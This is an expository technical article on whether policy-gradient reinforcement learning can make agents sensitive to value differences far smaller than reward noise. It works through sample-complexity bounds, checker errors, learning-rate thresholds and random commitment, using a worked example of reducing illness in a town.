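# Whether reinforcement learning can instill sensitivity to value differences smaller than reward noise

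## The question and the concepts it rests on

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a person or a program scores the action with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-reward actions become more likely. Developers use it, among other things, to shape how language models behave after the models have learned to predict text. The reward is usually noisy, meaning that the same action can earn different rewards on different occasions. Because training supplies only a finite number of rewards, this noise may hide small differences in value between actions.

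Suppose an agent's task is to reduce illness in a town. Its objective is impersonal, meaning that it sums the days of illness avoided over everyone affected and gives no special weight to the agent's own part. In one recurring situation, the agent can take action A, which avoids 5.01 days on average, or action B, which avoids 5.00, so the value difference (Δ) is 0.01. Each observed reward varies around its average with a standard deviation (σ) of 1, because weather and luck affect the result on a given day far more than the choice does. If this variation follows a bell curve, a single reward from A beats a single reward from B only 50.3 percent of the time. An ideal maximiser of expected utility, which knows the averages, takes A every time, and would do so even if the difference were a millionth of a day. The question is what an agent that has learned only from the rewards does.

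### From reward to policy

Training changes the agent's policy, the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each situation. The most common family of methods for doing this is called policy gradient. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) describes the standard form for language models. The algorithm draws a response from the policy, observes its reward and subtracts a baseline, ideally the average reward that the policy earns in that situation. The result is the advantage estimate, which is an estimate of how much better the response was than the policy's average. The algorithm makes the response more likely if this estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without the baseline, every reward near 5 would make whichever action preceded it more likely.

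One update on the two actions shows the difficulty. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a policy with one adjustable score per action, where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. After each draw, the chosen action's score changes by

η × (1 − its probability) × reward,

and every other action's score changes by −η × its own probability × reward. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Put the advantage estimate in place of the raw reward, let η be 0.1, and start both scores at zero, so that A and B each have a probability of 50 percent and the policy's average reward is 5.005. Suppose the draw falls on B and returns 5.805. The advantage estimate is 0.8. B's score rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, A's falls by the same amount, and B's probability goes up to 52 percent. The algorithm has worked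 as designed and has moved the policy towards the worse action.

Averaged over all possible draws, the update widens the gap between the two scores by 0.0005 in A's favour. Chance typically moves the gap by about 0.1 in either direction, two hundred times as much, so only about 50.2 percent of updates favour A. The outcome depends on whether the small average gain can add up before the random steps carry the policy somewhere from which it does not easily return.

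Real training draws many samples per update, which helps somewhat. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, the algorithm draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Xu and Ding point out that a small group makes the baseline noisy, and therefore the advantage estimates too. With eight responses in the town example, the baseline would have a standard error of about 0.35, thirty-five times Δ. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language model agents whose reasoning collapses during training, proves an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole gradient estimate, meaning the size of the expected effect divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. The ratio cannot exceed √G × s/σ, where G is the number of samples and s is the spread of reward across the policy's own choices. When the policy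 chooses A and B with equal probability, s is 0.005, so the ratio is at most 0.005 with one sample and 0.02 with sixteen.

### Fresh noise and fixed error

More samples help only against errors that average out. Fresh noise averages out because it varies independently from one observation to the next, like the weather in the town. A fixed error repeats for the same input. If the town's counting method credits B with an extra 0.02 days every time, B has the higher average reward, and more data will only make training more likely to favor B wrongly.

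*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves separate results for noisy and biased rewards in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Independent reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the gradient estimate correct on average and adds at most a variance term that is inversely proportional to the number of trial runs. With a biased reward, the estimate's expected squared error combines variance, which shrinks in the same way, with a term that depends on how the bias changes with the policy. More runs do not reduce that second term. On this account, a bias that adds the same amount to every action is harmless, but one that differs between actions does damage, and when the value difference Δ is 0.01, even a small variation in bias can be enough.

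Language models often get their rewards from automatic checkers, which compare an answer with a key or run a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checkers, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. Random errors are not always fresh noise, because a checker might misjudge a random selection of questions in the same way every time they return. Its errors would then average out over the training set but not on any one of those questions. The survey finds that random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors can do more harm. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), they delayed training, stalled it or made it collapse, depending on their type.

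Random errors also shrink the difference itself. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and A's chance of being correct is 0.01 higher than B's. If the checker passes a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and fails a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the formula in Gupta and Joshi multiplies the difference in expected reward by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. A checker that passes 10 percent of wrong answers and fails 20 percent of right ones therefore reduces the difference from 0.01 to 0.007. At J = 0 the difference disappears, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the policy then drifts regardless of the sample size.

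### Four questions in one

Whether training can make an agent sensitive to Δ breaks down into four questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Can the data reveal the difference?
2. Does the training method use what the data reveal?
3. Does the finished policy represent the difference?
4. Does the policy act on it?

A policy can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The number of observations needed to detect a value difference Δ under reward noise σ grows with the square of σ/Δ. But that calculation assumes an analyst who keeps the full record of rewards and weighs it well, whereas policy-gradient training typically uses each reward for one or a few gradient steps and then discards it.

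*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that a policy can fail to respond to a value difference even when the data make it clear. Its example has two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and no noise, so one trial of each is enough to identify the better action. Chung and colleagues trained policies with natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that rescales each step, and set the baseline at −1. Because both rewards were above the baseline, each update made the sampled action more likely, even when it was the worse one. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent settled on the action worth 0. The baseline is artificial, and any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the failure in this problem.

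A model can also represent something correctly and fail to act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had Gemma2 27B, a language model from Google, choose repeatedly among several options. The model had to calculate a score for each option from its average reward and the number of times it had been tried, then act on the scores. Its reasoning identified the highest-scoring option 89 percent of the time. The study measured the choices separately, and calls the failure to act on correct reasoning a "knowing-doing gap". Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Their broader measure of the gap is rougher, because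 it relies on values inferred from the model's own choices, and those values predicted only 45 percent of held-out actions even after the model had reasoned. Neither study concerns tiny differences, but if a model can move in a direction it has just reported as blocked, finding Δ inside a policy would not establish that the policy acts on it.

The four tests also don't form a strict hierarchy. A policy might choose A because it takes less time, and so pass the test of action without representing the difference in illness. A language model might also have learned from text that A works slightly better, even though no reward during training distinguished the two.

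### What "insensitive" can mean

If the agent does not reliably take A after training, "insensitive" can describe at least three very different outcomes.

The policy may keep its initial probabilities. If it gave A 30 percent before training, it still gives A about 30 percent afterward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for an input vanishes when the standard deviation of its reward under the model is small, even if the expected reward is far from the best achievable. *SPEED-RL* (2025) similarly shows that the expected improvement from a single update becomes negligible as the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero. In both cases, training does little to move the policy in the right direction, but random steps can still change it unless something damps them, such as a small learning rate,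 large batches or a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

Lattimore analyses how arbitrary commitment arises in a problem with two nearly equal good actions and many clearly bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it at different rates. Unless the learning rate is very small, training effectively "picks a winner" at random, and one of the two ends up with a probability close to 1. The proof is for a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, which Lattimore believes, but does not prove, is a good one. The finished agent would appear to have a firm preference, and only further training runs with different random draws would show that the preference arose by chance.

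The remaining possibility is a correct but very weak preference. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, starts from the fact that an optimal policy puts all its probability on the best actions, so when two actions are nearly tied, a minute change in reward can switch the behaviour completely. Adding an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, makes behaviour change gradually with reward, but it also means that the policy responds only weakly to small differences. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the best possible policy in the town example takes A 52.5 percent of the time. Although that policy has learned Δ perfectly, over 10,000 choices it would avoid only 2.5 more days of illness than an agent that tossed a coin, while the ideal maximiser would avoid 50 more.

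### The negative argument

Together, these ideas suggest an argument that reinforcement learning leaves agents indifferent to tiny impersonal gains. No published work appears to make the full argument, so the steps below combine claims that different authors have made for other purposes.

1. An agent that maximises an impersonal sum of value prefers A to B whenever A adds more to the sum, however little.
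2. A trained agent does not receive this preference ready-made. Its dispositions come from a finite number of updates, which rest on noisy rewards.
3. Where Δ is small beside σ, each update carries almost no information about which action is better, as the bound in *RAGEN-2* implies. The problem may get worse as training succeeds. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found across a range of examples that the ratio of noise to signal typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum.
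4. Training therefore produces no reliable disposition to take A. It keeps the initial probabilities, commits by chance or yields a preference too weak to matter.
5. The objective that the designers had in mind does not make up the shortfall. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argues that reward shapes the computations inside an agent and is not a utility function that the agent takes over.
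6. A tiny impersonal gain therefore does not change what the agent does. The agent is practically indifferent to it, whatever its stated objective implies.

Step 4 may not follow from step 3. The inference assumes that the policy learns about A and B only from rewards for A and B. But a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns from large differences in illness might carry over to small ones.

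Step 5 is weaker than it looks and can be used to argue against the conclusion. Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, has not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, and accepts that some agents may come to pursue reward. More importantly, if the agent's goals don't copy its reward, they can be finer-grained than the reward. An agent that had come to care about days of illness in general would choose A once it read the two averages, even though its training had never distinguished between them. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no other part of the agent's training gave it such a goal.

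Step 6 depends on what counts as indifference, which is partly a philosophical question. Indifference is a poor description of arbitrary commitment. An agent that takes B in 99 cases out of 100 because of lucky draws early in its training does not treat the two actions as equal, and it gives up 0.01 days of avoided illness nearly every time it chooses.

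## How much data it takes to detect a small difference

The negative argument starts from the fact that a single reward gives little information about which action is better. Statistics can quantify this. A hypothetical analyst records every reward in the town, tries each action n times, and then names the action with the higher average.

The average of n rewards has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), around a true value of Δ. The analyst names the right action unless luck pushes the difference below zero. To reach a given level of reliability, Δ has to equal some fixed number z of these standard deviations, which gives

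n = 2z² × (σ/Δ)².

With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, (σ/Δ)² is 10,000. Identifying the better action 97.5 percent of the time requires z = 1.96, which means about 77,000 trials of each action. Smaller samples identify it less often, but still more often than chance.

| Trials of each action | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 50.8% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 52.8% |
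| 1,000 | 0.045 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 76.0% |
| 77,000 | 0.0051 | 97.5% |

Small differences take many trials to detect because the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If A's advantage were 0.001 days, the analyst would need 7.7 million trials of each action, and if it were a millionth of a day, 7.7 trillion. The number is also proportional to the square of σ, so halving σ cuts it to a quarter.

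### Why no method avoids the cost

A cleverer analyst might decide after each reward which action to try next, and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove a limit for all such methods. Their setting is a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. They require a method to name the better of two arms with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever the two averages happen to be. If both arms have bell-curve noise with a known standard deviation σ, the expected number of trials, counting both arms, is at least

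8 × (σ/Δ)² × ln(1/(2.4δ)).

For the town, with δ = 0.025, the bound is about 225,000 trials. This is more than the 154,000 trials of the simple test (77,000 of each action) because the bound applies to methods that must work for every possible difference, while choosing 77,000 required already knowing Δ.

The proof compares the real town with an imaginary one in which both actions avoid about 5.005 days on average and B is very slightly better. A method that meets the requirement has to name A at least 97.5 percent of the time in the real town and at most 2.5 percent of the time in the imaginary one. It can tell the towns apart only by their rewards, and each reward gives very little evidence about which town it came from. The proof measures this evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable a reward is in the real town than in the imaginary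 one. Each trial contributes (Δ/2)²/(2σ²), or 0.0000125. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the expected total must reach at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), here 2.8, and dividing 2.8 by 0.0000125 gives the figure of about 225,000 trials. This technique is called a change of measure because it calculates the probability of the same events under two different assumptions.

The argument works only if the agent cannot rule out the imaginary town. The bound would not apply to an agent that could do so from experience in other situations, which is why pooling across situations matters so much later on. When each action must be learned from its own rewards, only modest savings in trials are possible. Even if the analyst knew both averages and only had to work out which action had which, the best sequential test would take around 74,000 trials in total. If one action were noisier than the other, trying it more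 often would save at most half the trials. With equal noise, no split of the trials beats an equal one, and a stopping rule that Herbert Robbins published in 1970 reaches the bound as δ approaches zero.

Comparing more options takes more samples. In *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) establish how many are needed for any number of options with bell-curve noise, up to constant factors. They verified their main theorems with the proof-checking program Lean. The number of samples is proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over all the inferior options, multiplied by ln(1/δ) plus a term that grows when the differences are of many different sizes. Nine rivals that each fall 0.01 short of A therefore require about nine times as many samples as one. Not knowing the smallest difference in advance adds surprisingly little to the total. In their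 algorithm, the addition is of order 1/Δ² times a factor that rises only from about 2.5 to 3.4 as Δ falls from 0.01 to a millionth.

None of these formulas contains a value of Δ below which rewards stop being informative. When the noise is fresh on each trial, smaller differences take more trials to detect, so the training budget determines which differences can be detected reliably. A million trials of each action are enough to find a difference of 0.0028 with 97.5 percent reliability, and a hundred million are enough for 0.00028. Even with smaller differences, the better action is still slightly more likely to have the higher average reward. More data do not remove fixed error, however.

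### The same gain as a rare event

So far every trial has carried a little evidence, but a gain of the same expected size can also come from an event so rare that almost no trial carries any. Suppose that A and B each avoid 5.00 days of illness on average, with the usual noise, but that one time in a million A also prevents an outbreak that would have caused 10,000 days of illness in the town. This adds 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 days per choice to A's expected benefit, so Δ is the same as before and an ideal maximiser of expected utility prefers A exactly as strongly.

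After 77,000 trials of A, the chance that the record contains at least one prevented outbreak is about 7 percent. If it does, A's average rises by 0.13 days and the analyst picks A almost for certain. Otherwise the two records differ only by luck, and the analyst picks A half the time. Overall, the analyst is right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent for the same number of trials before.

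This is consistent with the (σ/Δ)² law. The possibility of an outbreak raises the variance of A's reward from 1 to about 101, so the formula gives about 3.9 million trials of each action. A bell curve is a poor approximation when the event happens only a few times, but a direct calculation gives a similar figure of 3.7 million trials of A for a 97.5 percent chance of seeing one prevented outbreak. More generally, a gain with expected value Δ that occurs with a small probability p must have size Δ/p, which adds about Δ²/p to the variance. (σ/Δ)² is then at least about 1/p, even with no other noise.

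Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, study this kind of problem with online advertising in mind. Perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks on an advertisement, and only a small percentage of those buy anything. They keep the average payoff of each arm constant while making the payoffs rarer and larger. As the probability p of a payoff falls, the information in each trial shrinks at least in proportion to p, so the number of trials needed grows at least as fast as 1/p.

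Rare gains are also harder to learn because an analyst can't tell from the record that one is missing. In a record without an outbreak, A's rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, and an analyst who estimated σ from them would conclude that 77,000 trials were enough. Ruling out such surprises requires some prior limit on the size of payoffs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume a known maximum for each arm. *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2019) proves that some restriction on the possible reward distributions is necessary. If they include, for example, every distribution with light tails and no upper limit, a method that keeps its error probability below δ needs an infinite number of trials on average. However long the record is, it could lack a rare payoff large enough to reverse the ranking.

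When the number of trials is set in advance, choosing a larger number can reduce the probability of error exponentially, provided the tails of the reward distribution have known limits. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) proves that no method can guarantee this without such limits. This qualifies the claim that noise only increases the number of trials needed. When gains may be arbitrarily rare and arbitrarily large, no finite number of trials may be enough for a guarantee.

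### Small mistakes are cheap one at a time

When two actions differ so little in value that the difference is hard to detect, choosing the worse one does little harm. The difference in value between the best and second-best actions is called the action gap. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses it to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off.

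Suppose an agent's estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most ε. It can choose the worse of two actions only if the gap is 2ε or less, because errors of that size cannot reverse a wider one. When it does choose wrongly, it loses the gap, which is again at most 2ε. The average loss then depends on how many situations have gaps that small. Farahmand assumes that the share of situations with a gap between zero and t is at most c × t^ζ, where a larger ζ means fewer near-ties. Multiplying the largest possible loss by this share gives a bound of

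2ε × c × (2ε)^ζ,

and a further factor allows for mistakes that lead the agent into worse situations later. If gaps are spread evenly near zero, ζ is 1, and halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In Farahmand's simulation of a random walk along a chain of 500 states, the loss did fall considerably faster than the error. After k rounds of computation the error had shrunk roughly as 0.95 to the power k, and the loss roughly as 0.95 to the power 1.85k.

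Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, derives a similar bound for agents that use neural networks to estimate the value of situations, and shows with a matching example that the bound's exponent cannot be improved. Kolomeytsev also constructs a case where error in the scores used to choose actions keeps the loss permanently above zero. Small gaps limit the loss from such a persistent error but don't eliminate it.

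Some training methods deliberately neglect near-ties. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) train a policy to imitate the choices that its value estimates recommend, and weight each mistake by the estimated difference in value between the actions. The policy then follows the recommendations closely where a wrong choice would lose a lot of value, and less closely where the actions are almost equal. They argue that counting all mistakes equally can produce surprisingly bad policies, especially when the policy is too simple to get every situation right. An agent with an impersonal aggregate objective would have reason to do the same, because if it can be accurate about large differences or small ones but not both, it achieves a higher total by being accurate about the large ones.

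### When the losses add up

The argument that mistakes between nearly equal actions lose little reward is weaker when the agent keeps repeating them. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Cake brings an immediate reward, but half the time it leads to a permanently bad state. Eating cake once and then always abstaining loses only ε compared with never eating it. But an estimate that is off by ε can lead the agent to eat cake at every opportunity, which loses ε/(1 − γ/2), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. With γ close to 1, the loss is nearly 2ε. It is no larger only because the bad state soon ends the series of choices. If each mistake lost ε and always led back to the same choice, the total loss would be ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is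 0.99.

The same paper shows how this matters in control problems with very short time steps. The task was to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal one kilometre away. A typical successful ride took 50,000 or more decisions, one every hundredth of a second, so each decision contributed almost nothing to success. When Bellemare and colleagues computed values on a coarse grid by the standard method, the early policies circled the goal forever. The researchers then changed the calculation to assume that an agent returning to the same state repeats its action, which widens the gap between good and bad actions without changing which is best. The resulting policies learned to balance sooner and reached the goal sooner. This change addresses errors from the coarse grid, but it adds no reward data, so it cannot reduce the number of trials needed to detect Δ.

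If an agent always takes B, the town loses 0.01 days per choice. The total loss is one day after 100 choices and 100 days after 10,000, which equals the standard deviation of the total from luck alone, σ√10,000 = 100. Beyond 10,000 choices, which is again (σ/Δ)², the loss exceeds that standard deviation. An observer of the totals would therefore begin to notice the mistake at roughly the scale where the analyst could begin to detect the difference.

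An objective that sums value over everyone affected includes the loss whether or not anyone could notice it. The loss becomes serious when an agent makes far more choices after training than during it. Suppose developers try each action 10,000 times, keep the one with the higher average, and then deploy the agent for a billion choices. They have a 24 percent chance of keeping B, so the expected loss is 2.4 million days of illness. An agent that kept learning would do far better. A theorem that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985, which Kaufmann and colleagues restate, gives the least regret (the total expected reward lost by not always taking the best action) that any consistently good method can achieve in the long run. With bell-curve noise, this minimum is 2σ²/Δ times the natural logarithm of the number of choices. For a billion choices, that is about 4,100 days, less than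 a five-hundredth of the expected loss when learning stops after training.

Large losses can also accumulate when no one situation matters much. An agent might face a million different situations, each with its own near-tie of 0.01 days. Suppose it tries each action 8 times per situation in training, and each situation then arises 100 times. Each wrong decision about a near-tie loses at most one day in total, but if the agent gets 49 percent of them wrong, the town loses about 490,000 days. Trying each action 77,000 times in every situation would take 154 billion trials, so in practice the agent could recover this loss only by learning something that the situations have in common.

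### The price in policy-gradient training

Timor and colleagues work out how much reward noise adds to the variance of policy-gradient updates. They consider REINFORCE with K independent runs of H steps each, and give every reward fresh noise with variance σ². The added variance is at most

σ² × H × W² / (K × (1 − γ)²),

where W² measures how strongly the probability of an action responds to the policy's parameters. (It is the expected value of the largest squared gradient of the log-probability in a run.)

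In the town a run is a single action, so H is 1 and γ drops out. When the policy gives A and B equal probability, W² is 0.5 and the noise adds a variance of 0.5/K. The true gradient has a length of only 0.0035. For the update to favour A 97.5 percent of the time, K must be about 154,000, the same number the analyst needed for both actions together. The policy-gradient estimate therefore uses the runs as efficiently as the analyst did, provided that the baseline is accurate and all the runs go into one update. Real training spreads the runs over many updates, so the learning rate also matters and the calculation doesn't apply directly.

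The variance can be much higher in longer runs. With 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the factor H/(1 − γ)² is a million. This is an upper limit, and the actual variance may be far lower, but it shows how noise in the rewards from the rest of the run could hide a small benefit from one action.

Developers can spend their budget on less noisy rewards, for instance by averaging the scores of several people, or on more runs. Timor and colleagues reduce this choice to finding the cost of scoring a run, c, that minimizes c × σ²(c), where σ²(c) is the variance of the noise left at that cost. A fixed budget buys a number of runs proportional to 1/c, so the bound on the added variance is proportional to this product.

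Whether to buy fewer, cleaner rewards or more, noisier ones depends on how quickly extra spending reduces the noise. If doubling the cost of a reward cuts its variance by more than half, the cleanest rewards are best, and if it cuts the variance by less than half, the cheapest are. Averaging independent scorers breaks even, because two scorers cost twice as much as one and halve the variance. If the variance instead falls linearly to zero at some maximum price, both very cheap and perfect rewards minimise the bound, and a middling price is the worst choice. When no amount of spending can remove part of the noise, as with the weather in the town, the cheapest rewards are again best, because they allow more runs to average that noise out. This comparison omits the variance that the estimate would have even with perfect rewards. More runs reduce that variance too, so including it further favours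 more, cheaper rewards. The comparison also assumes that cheap rewards are only noisier, and their advantage could vanish if cheap scorers shared a bias.

The number of runs needed also rises as the policy moves away from equal probabilities, because one of the two actions then appears less often. If the policy gives A 99 percent, an update needs about 25 times as many runs to be equally reliable, or 3.9 million in the town. The same factor applies if the policy has drifted by chance to giving B 99 percent, so correcting that mistake takes many more runs than it would at equal probabilities. Han and Yang find that in some regimes the ratio of noise to signal grows without limit, which can make training unstable or cause the policy to collapse.

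## What policy-gradient training does with a difference it cannot detect

The analyst in the town named an action only after the last trial, but in policy-gradient training each reward slightly changes how likely the agent is to try each action next. Early luck can therefore prevent the later trials that would have corrected it. How often this happens depends mostly on the learning rate, η.

### A drift and a random walk

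With two actions, the state of the policy comes down to one number, the gap Z between A's score and B's. A's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−Z)), which is 50 percent when Z is 0, 99 percent when Z is 4.6 and 1 percent when Z is −4.6. Under the update rule given earlier, a draw of A with advantage estimate X changes the gap by 2η(1 − p)X, and a draw of B changes it by −2ηpX. If the baseline is accurate, one update changes the gap on average by

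2η × p(1 − p) × Δ,

with a variance of almost exactly

4η² × p(1 − p) × σ².

Lattimore derives the equivalent expressions for any number of actions in the continuous-time version of the algorithm.

The average change is a steady drift towards A, and the noise adds a random walk on top of it. Because p(1 − p) appears in both expressions, drift and variance shrink together as either action comes to dominate. Their ratio stays the same throughout, so a lopsided policy slows the contest down without tilting it. The standard mathematics of a random walk with drift then gives the chance that B reaches a probability of 99 percent before A does:

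1 / (1 + 99^(Δ/(ησ²))).

The table applies this to the town, where Δ is 0.01 and σ is 1. It treats many small steps as one continuous movement.

| Learning rate η | Chance that B reaches 99% first | Average updates until A or B reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 5,800 |
| 0.02 | 9% | 113,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 310,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.01% | 765,000 |

At η = 0.1, more than a third of training runs end up almost certain to take the worse action. An analyst with the same 5,800 rewards would do only slightly better, naming the wrong action 35 percent of the time. But the analyst would know how weak the evidence was, whereas the policy ends up giving one action a probability of 99 percent. At η = 0.01, training needs about 310,000 draws for 99 percent of runs to reach a 99 percent probability of taking A, and the analyst's simple test needs about 216,000 for the same reliability. Policy gradient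 can therefore find a difference of a hundredth of the noise with a reasonable amount of data, if the learning rate is no larger than about Δ/σ².

Batch size and the baseline both affect the threshold. Averaging m draws in each update divides the variance by m, which has the same effect on the odds as dividing the learning rate by m and uses the same total number of draws. Without a baseline, the mean square of the rewards would replace σ² in the formula. Rewards in the town are near 5, so their mean square is about 26, and the learning rate would have to be 26 times smaller to compensate.

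### Why the better action wins eventually

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024) prove in *Small steps no more* that if rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward, the policy's probability of taking the best action is certain to converge to 1 at any constant learning rate. Under these conditions, a run that has come to favor a worse action will eventually recover.

The proof first shows that the algorithm never keeps drawing a single action forever. When an action's probability p is close to 1, each further draw of it barely changes the scores, because the update is scaled by 1 − p. Even if the agent drew only that action, the combined probability of the others would shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, so the agent will always eventually draw another action. Because the agent draws at least two actions infinitely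 often, the drift accumulates faster than the noise and eventually determines the outcome. Natural policy gradient lacks this guarantee and can, with some probability, keep drawing a worse action forever.

The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Mei and colleagues ran simulations with four actions worth 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 on average, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained ten policies for a million steps at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, all the policies converged quickly. At 100, one of the ten was still far from the best action at the end, and at 1,000, three were. These failures had little to do with a shortage of information, because the best action led the second-best by 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, and the analyst could have told them apart with 97.5 percent reliability after four trials of each.

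A rough calculation for the two-action case shows why recovery is so slow. The chance that B's lead in score ever reaches x is e^(−xΔ/(ησ²)). At that point A's probability is about e^(−x), so the agent takes A only about once in e^x draws, and it learns almost nothing in between. After t updates, the runs still stuck are roughly those in which B's lead reached ln t, and their share is proportional to

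t^(−Δ/(ησ²)).

In the town with η = 0.1, the exponent is −0.1, so training a thousand times as long would only halve the share of failed runs.

### Where the learning rate becomes too large

*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proves this threshold for two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. If η is slightly below Δ, the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, T, which is the best any method can achieve. If η is slightly above Δ, the regret on some problems grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − Δ/η).

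In their example, one action gives a reward of +1 or −1, with an average of Δ, and another always gives 0. A short run of −1 rewards at the start lowers the better action's probability so far that the agent may never try it again within T choices. Such a run needs only on the order of log T unlucky draws, so its probability shrinks slowly as T increases.

Baudry and colleagues conjecture that on difficult problems the policy's expected squared shortfall from certainty falls as t^(−Δ/η), which matches the rough calculation above when σ is 1. In their simulations, they trained 10,000 policies at each of four learning rates on two actions that both paid +1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0. They counted a run as a failure if its regret was higher than that of choosing by coin toss. If the share of failures follows the conjecture, quadrupling the number of choices should multiply it by 4^(−Δ/η).

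| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 choices | Failed after 20,000 choices | Ratio | 4^(−Δ/η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Δ | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 3.6% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5Δ | 19.9% | 15.5% | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The fit is close, even though the failure count is not quite the quantity in the conjecture. In a second experiment, with ten actions, the final regrets formed two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failed runs, with few in between. At the largest learning rate, 30 percent of runs were in the failed cluster. Arbitrary commitment should produce this pattern, which an average over runs would hide.

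Below the threshold, the results are very good. Lattimore proves a similar bound for bell-curve noise in continuous time. With η = 0.005 in the town, the bound limits regret over a billion choices to about 1,400 days, provided the agent keeps learning throughout. This can be lower than the 4,100-day minimum given earlier because that minimum applies to methods that work without knowing Δ, and setting η to half of Δ requires knowing a good deal about Δ.

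Developers rarely know the size of a difference they have not yet detected. For two actions, Baudry and colleagues show that setting the learning rate η to √(log T/T) keeps regret over T choices to the order of √(T log T), whatever Δ is. For a billion choices, this rate is about 0.00014. The guarantee is not useful for differences below about 0.0003, because it allows the agent to take the worse action every time. So even with a carefully chosen rate, some differences are too small for the agent to learn within a given budget, much as the (σ/Δ)² law makes some too small for an analyst to detect.

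With more than two actions, the learning rate must also shrink in inverse proportion to their number, K. The best action's score is updated in the same way whether there is one alternative or many identical ones, so its probability can rise too fast for the agent to explore all the alternatives properly. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that the true threshold is near 2Δ/K.

### How training "picks a winner"

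If some of the other actions are much worse than A and B, the learning rate may have to be even smaller. Suppose the town has twenty possible actions. A avoids 5.01 days of illness, B avoids 5.00, and each of the other eighteen avoids 4. Each action starts with a probability of 5 percent, and early luck then raises B's probability to 6 percent and lowers the probabilities of the eighteen worse actions.

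The policy's average is now about 4.11 days, so A and B both beat it by nearly 0.9. In expectation, an update raises an action's score by η times its probability times its advantage over the average. For A this is η × 0.05 × 0.8995, or 0.0450η, and for B it is η × 0.06 × 0.8895, or 0.0534η. B's lead therefore grows by 0.0084η. If A and B were equally good, it would grow by 0.0089η. The large difference between good and bad actions makes B's lead grow, and the true difference between A and B slows that growth only very slightly.

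This is the mechanism behind Lattimore's finding that training "picks a winner". In the two-action town, the drift always favours A. When there are also bad actions, it can favour B, because the more probable of the two good actions gets more of the credit for being better than the bad ones. This feedback lasts until the bad actions have almost no probability, and by then either A or B has nearly all of it. The policy then faces a two-action problem, possibly starting with nearly all its probability on B.

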